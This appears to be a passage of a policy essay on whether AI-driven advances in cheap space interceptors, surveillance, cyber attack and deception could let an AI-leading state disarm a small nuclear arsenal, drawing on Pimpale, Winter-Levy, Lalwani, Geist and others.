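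In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more detailed case that requires less powerful AI. He argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. He compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it, which strategists call the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence is at a disadvantage. If automated engineering cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defence would have the advantage.

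Pimpale sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, when AI does nearly all routine office work and most programming but is not necessarily superintelligent. The leading state uses it to design satellites, interceptors and guidance systems, and can disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. The state could prepare in secret, for example by hiding radar satellites inside a commercial communications network, so that its rival would not build countermeasures. Preparing openly might get the rival to give in without a fight, but would also give it time to respond. Pimpale leaves the smaller nuclear powers aside, saying that the tactics against them would be largely the same.

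AI has already moved faster than Pimpale expected. In his longer post, he estimated that the AI of 2026 could complete one-hour tasks with 80 percent accuracy, and that AI would handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also reported a common view that AI lacked creativity in research. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The AI in Pimpale's scenario may therefore arrive well before the mid-2030s, but his satellites may not arrive correspondingly sooner, because they have to be manufactured.

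### Whether AI would make interceptors cheap enough

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth of its present level. He bases this partly on the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration, both of which AI might largely take over. The other 31 to 51 percent goes on building and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would still be about a third to a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

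There are some reasons to think they might. Production includes a lot of engineering work on testing and quality, and the price of each component includes its maker's research costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Military suppliers also pay for extra paperwork and for staff with security clearances. But Pimpale concedes that mass production depends on unwritten know-how, which AI may struggle to learn. The forecast depends heavily on whether AI can learn this know-how.

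Pimpale estimates that a fleet of 100,000 interceptors could be put in orbit for about $20 billion. Each weighs about a tonne, so launching them at a future price of $100 a kilogram would cost $10 billion. Building them at $100,000 each would cost another $10 billion. At today's Falcon 9 price, which he gives as roughly $1,600 a kilogram, the launches would cost $160 billion. The interceptors would also have to be far cheaper than those of Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American plan from the 1980s. He puts the cost of those at about $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money.

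An attacker would need far fewer than 100,000 interceptors in orbit to stop missiles from six trucks. The American Physical Society estimates that it takes about 1,600 to stop one solid-fuelled missile, so stopping six launched together would take about 9,600. The table gives the total cost at several prices per satellite. Where an estimate lists the launch cost separately, the price includes it.

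| Price of each satellite | Cost of stopping six missiles | Cost of stopping one more |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | $211 billion | $35 billion |
| $4.3 million (implied by Lair and colleagues' total) | $41 billion | $6.9 billion |
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | $1.9 billion | $320 million |
| $12,500 (invented) | $120 million | $20 million |

Pimpale compares a $100,000 interceptor with a $1 million missile, but this leaves out the interceptors that are in the wrong place. If an extra missile costs the small state $20 million, the AI-leading state would have to spend 16 times as much to match it, even at his price. For interceptors in orbit, the cost-exchange ratio would favour the defence only if each one cost less than $12,500.

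But the ratio matters much less when one side is far richer. At Pimpale's price, a defence against all six missiles would cost under $2 billion, plus replacements every few years, while the United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence. The small state would run out of money for missiles long before the AI-leading state ran out for satellites. His conclusion is therefore stronger for a small arsenal than for a large one, though mostly because of the attacker's budget.

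Cheaper ground-based interceptors would help too. Pimpale expects their price to fall from $70 million to about $3 million each. If a warhead travelled among 44 objects that looked alike, firing four interceptors at each object would take 176 interceptors, costing $12.3 billion at today's price or $528 million at the price he expects. The silos, at about $21 million each, would then cost more than the interceptors unless several interceptors shared a silo. He also suggests using lasers to identify decoys. A laser pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, and the vapour would push a light balloon off course but barely move a heavy warhead. American researchers studied this kind of technique in the 1980s, but nobody has put such a weapon into service.

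### How far the doubts apply to ten warheads

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* and in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They mostly assume that AI improves gradually enough for threatened states to respond, and are less confident about what would happen if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months.

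Their best evidence on the limits of sensing concerns submarines. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are very quiet, and the hunter may have to search tens of millions of square miles. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, also point out that physics limits how much information engine noise can carry through churning water. None of this helps a state without missile submarines. The physical limits that still protect it are those on seeing into tunnels and under thick cover.

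The number of targets also matters. Winter-Levy writes that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos simultaneously, after rehearsing thousands of steps with no room for error. A plan to destroy a depot, a garrison, two airfields and six trucks would be much shorter, and fewer things could go wrong.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker would want to be nearly certain of success, because one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, while a missed truck carries one. A 1 percent chance of missing such a submarine leaves an average of two surviving warheads, twice as many as if the attacker were certain to miss one truck. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought about whether such differences matter. Many academics think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be so devastating that it makes little sense to talk of winning.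 American governments have long aimed at damage limitation, because they consider losing two cities very different from losing 20. Someone who holds the second view would be much more willing to risk attacking a small arsenal, because a failed attack would most likely lead to one or two explosions, and at worst ten.

Scarce data protects a small state more than a large one. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train software on. A new nuclear state with six launcher trucks may never have shown them in public. Winter-Levy adds that a state can stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data its rival uses to train missile defences. If the rival has observed only five tests, one misleading test makes up a fifth of that data.

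Ethics and public opinion may also hold an attacker back. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it. Pimpale replies that the accurate, low-yield weapons that Lieber and Press studied could change public attitudes, because a strike on a large arsenal might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A strike on a small arsenal could kill far fewer, especially with conventional weapons, so ethics and public opinion would probably restrain an attacker less.

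Goldstein and Salib suggest that a desperate state could threaten to cause nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate, by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. Missile defences could not stop the detonation, but ten warheads would almost certainly be too few to cause nuclear winter.

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is one of the few works to apply these arguments to small arsenals. It assumes superintelligent AI and asks which countries the United States could overpower. It concludes that China would probably be safe, because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Small nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm, according to the essay, because their forces are less varied and missile defences could cope with their few warheads. The essay also argues that finding and destroying weapons would probably not be enough by itself,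 even with superintelligence, and that an attacker would rely on missile defence to stop the rest. This is reasonable for a force of hundreds of warheads, but an attacker with superintelligent AI might not need much missile defence against a force of six trucks.

The essay adds that a state leading in AI could wear down small powers through economic pressure without attacking their weapons, because most of them depend on outsiders. North Korea, for instance, relies on China for food and coal. Winter-Levy is sceptical. He says the United States and South Korea together already have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, but have had little success in getting it to concede anything it cares about. This is good evidence that wealth alone does not overcome a small arsenal, though Chinese trade has also helped North Korea hold out.

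### Cyber attack on the command system

Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear command system, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might not need to stop the launch order altogether, because disrupting warning or communications for a few hours would give it more time to find the remaining weapons. The extra time could be very valuable against a force with only six trucks, because the attacker could send all its drones and aircraft after any it had missed.

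Small states have fewer backups. The American system for warning, command and communications has more than 150 parts, while a new nuclear state may have one command bunker and two or three ways to reach its crews. But a simple system can be harder to attack remotely. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, and that the first ones contained no computing equipment. IAPS notes that a state can completely isolate its command system from outside networks. AI can find flaws in software very quickly, but this will not help an attacker much if the small state sends its orders by courier or over a buried telephone line.

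Winter-Levy gives further reasons to doubt that a cyber attack would work. An attacker would need access to the victim's system long before the strike, and if the victim discovered the intrusion, it might think an attack had begun. The attacker also could not safely test its methods on the real system, and a copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original. Even a successful cyber attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. A small state could give its truck crews similar letters.

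Fear of AI could lead a small state to make its own arsenal more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to consider giving more people the authority to launch or installing automatic launch systems. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate, the more likely it is to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. If so, a state with ten warheads would be among the most tempted to let software decide whether an attack is under way. There have been too few real nuclear attacks for such software to learn from, so it would have to learn from simulations and might raise a false alarm.

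### AI as an aid to deception

AI can help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), is the best-known advocate of this view. Lalwani cites Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception enough to offset its benefits for surveillance. According to Winter-Levy, Geist also thinks some of the attacker's problems may be too computationally complex for even extremely advanced AI to solve, though Winter-Levy is not sure he agrees with this stronger claim.

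The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a "fog-of-war machine" that inserts fake pictures into satellite feeds, gives false data to detection software and imitates officers in the nuclear chain of command. A small state would struggle to insert fake pictures into the feeds of an opponent with much better AI, because it would have to break into that opponent's systems. The small state has far more control over what the satellites detect. Both sides in Ukraine have used decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar echo of real equipment. AI could help a small state plan the daily movements and radio messages of ten decoys to match those of real trucks.

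The small state gains more from disguising its six launchers than from building decoys, unless the attacker is short of weapons or wants to use only conventional ones. An attacker with nuclear weapons to spare can strike everything that looks like a launcher, but it won't target a launcher that it has mistaken for a lorry.

Good deception can also protect a weapon without deterring an attack. Suppose the small state hides a seventh truck so well that the attacker never suspects it exists. The truck survives, but the attacker feels safe, strikes the other six and loses a city to the seventh. To deter the attack, the small state needs the attacker to suspect a seventh truck exists but be unable to find it.

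The Modern War Institute thinks such uncertainty might discourage a first strike, or might lead states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. Geist calls the consequences of a world dominated by deception "far from obvious". Heavier spying is a danger for a small state, because finding even two of its hiding places may expose a third of its trucks.

### The race between attacker and defender

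Winter-Levy says the outcome will probably depend on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. Design is only part of the attacker's work. Suppose a satellite programme takes five years, three for design and software and two for testing, building factories and launching. If AI makes the design and software work ten times faster, the programme takes 2.3 years. Even if that work took no time, the programme would still take two years. Pimpale acknowledges that the steps AI can't speed up end up taking most of the time, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.

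Launch capacity could also limit an attacker. With rockets that carry 100 tonnes each, it would need 1,000 flights to launch Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors, or almost one a day for three years. But it would need only 96 flights to launch the 9,600 interceptors that could stop six missiles. A state leading in AI might therefore be ready to attack a small arsenal long before a large one.

The table compares estimates of how long each side's main measures would take.

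| Measure | Who takes it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Covering roads with mesh and fabric | Small state | Weeks to months, by Pimpale's estimate |
| Digging a large tunnel network | Small state | More than ten years for China's |
| Building a surveillance network able to find submarines | AI-leading state | Two to four years, by Pimpale's estimate |
| Building a defence against a weakened second strike | AI-leading state | Three to five years, by Pimpale's estimate |
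| Analysing existing intelligence with better AI | AI-leading state | Possibly very little |

If the small state starts early, it can cover its roads before the attacker has built all its satellites and interceptors. It probably can't dig a large tunnel network in time without AI and machinery of its own. Pimpale thinks the attacker's faster research would let it counter each of the defender's measures before the defender could think of another. That is plausible for software and sensors, but less convincing for a thick roof or a tunnel, which may remain effective for years after the attacker understands how it works.

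The small state may also not know when to start. It can see rocket launches and new satellites, but Winter-Levy points out that a rival could use AI to get far more from intelligence it already collects, without any visible sign. In 1949 the United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive particles caught in filters on weather aircraft. The Modern War Institute notes that there is unlikely to be a similar way to detect superintelligence. If the small state waits for proof that its hiding places no longer work, it may act too late.

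However, armed forces take time to adopt inventions. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and political approval to take much longer than a technical breakthrough. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory describe how slowly the American nuclear force changes. Even modest modifications to a warhead typically take a decade, and the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. They worry that a rival with AI could find ways to defeat such weapons faster than the United States could modify them. A small state has the same problem and far less money, although it could repaint, re-equip or re-route six trucks in a few weeks.

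The new nuclear state could also use AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are not far behind the best commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them were about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Pimpale had expected Russia to depend on open models several years behind the frontier. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is larger than these estimates, but it may still be much smaller than Pimpale assumed.

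With such a model, a small state could plan truck movements between satellite passes, look for weaknesses in its own networks and train its crews. It would not have to reveal its questions to a foreign company. But it would still need chips and electricity, and Pimpale warns that relying on another country's AI in the armed forces is a serious security risk. The small state also could not use the model to find out exactly what the attacker's secret sensors can see. An attacker with similar software might have thousands of times as many computers to run it on, along with all the satellite data.

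The defender may not need to match the attacker's AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that many countermeasures are simple, such as netting, decoys and faster trucks. A model three months behind the frontier is probably good enough to design a fabric cover. The small state's bigger problem is building the cover, keeping the crews disciplined and paying for these measures year after year.

### Trusting a list that nobody can check

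Before attacking, the AI-leading state's leaders would have to believe that they knew about every weapon. Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts that the president would accept this without question, because the system would need to have overcome every Chinese countermeasure. Leaders would more easily believe a list of ten warheads than a list of 600, so a wrong list of ten could be more dangerous.

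Generous and colleagues explain that AI is especially useful for problems whose answers are easy to check, because a state can try thousands of solutions and keep the one that works. A computer can check a mathematical proof, for example, but a state that has found six trucks has no similar way to check that there isn't a seventh.

The attacker could still test the system by hiding trucks on its own territory and checking whether the system found them all. To be 95 percent confident that the system failed less than 1 percent of the time, the attacker would need about 300 exercises in a row without a failure. It could run that many, but its own crews might not hide trucks in the same ways as the enemy's. It could also have the system predict where known enemy trucks would go, then watch where they went. That would test whether the system could follow the trucks on its list, but not whether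 the list was complete.

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by comparing two separate counts, and an attacker could do something similar. Suppose satellites find six trucks and informers independently identify four. The estimated total is

(6 × 4) ÷ the number that appear in both counts

If all four trucks that informers reported are among the six that satellites found, the estimate is six. If only three are, the estimate is eight, which suggests that both sources have missed something. The method assumes that every truck has a fair chance of appearing in either count. A truck hidden from the start, with a crew that nobody talks about, would appear in neither, so the estimate could be six when the real number was seven.

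Leaders may trust the system anyway. Horowitz describes a common cycle in how people treat new technology. Early enthusiasm makes them overconfident, and they stop looking for the machine's mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. After some disappointments they may trust it too little, even once it has become reliable. Their expectations match what it can do only after they gain experience with it. An attacker would have very little experience of disarming strikes before it had to decide whether to launch one.

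The table compares the risk leaders believe they face with the actual risk, for an attacker that would accept a 5 percent risk of retaliation.

| Risk according to the leaders | Real risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | They attack and will probably succeed |
| 2% | 40% | They attack and may well lose a city |
| 40% | 2% | They hold back, although the small state's force is nearly useless |
| 40% | 40% | They hold back, with good reason |

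Overconfidence produces the second case, in which the small state's weapons have a fair chance of surviving and reaching their targets but do not prevent the war. Distrust of AI produces the third, and it could protect a small state for some years after its hiding places no longer concealed its weapons. China benefited similarly in the 1970s, when its rivals overestimated its missile force.

The AI-leading state might reduce the risk of trusting an incomplete list of warheads by using several AI systems, for instance by having one argue that a warhead is missing. But if the systems all learned from the same pictures and reports, they might all miss the same truck. The small state could also try to weaken its opponent's confidence by occasionally letting a satellite see a truck where the opponent doesn't expect one. This would give away a hiding place and might frighten the opponent into searching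 harder, but it would also show the opponent's leaders that their list could be wrong.
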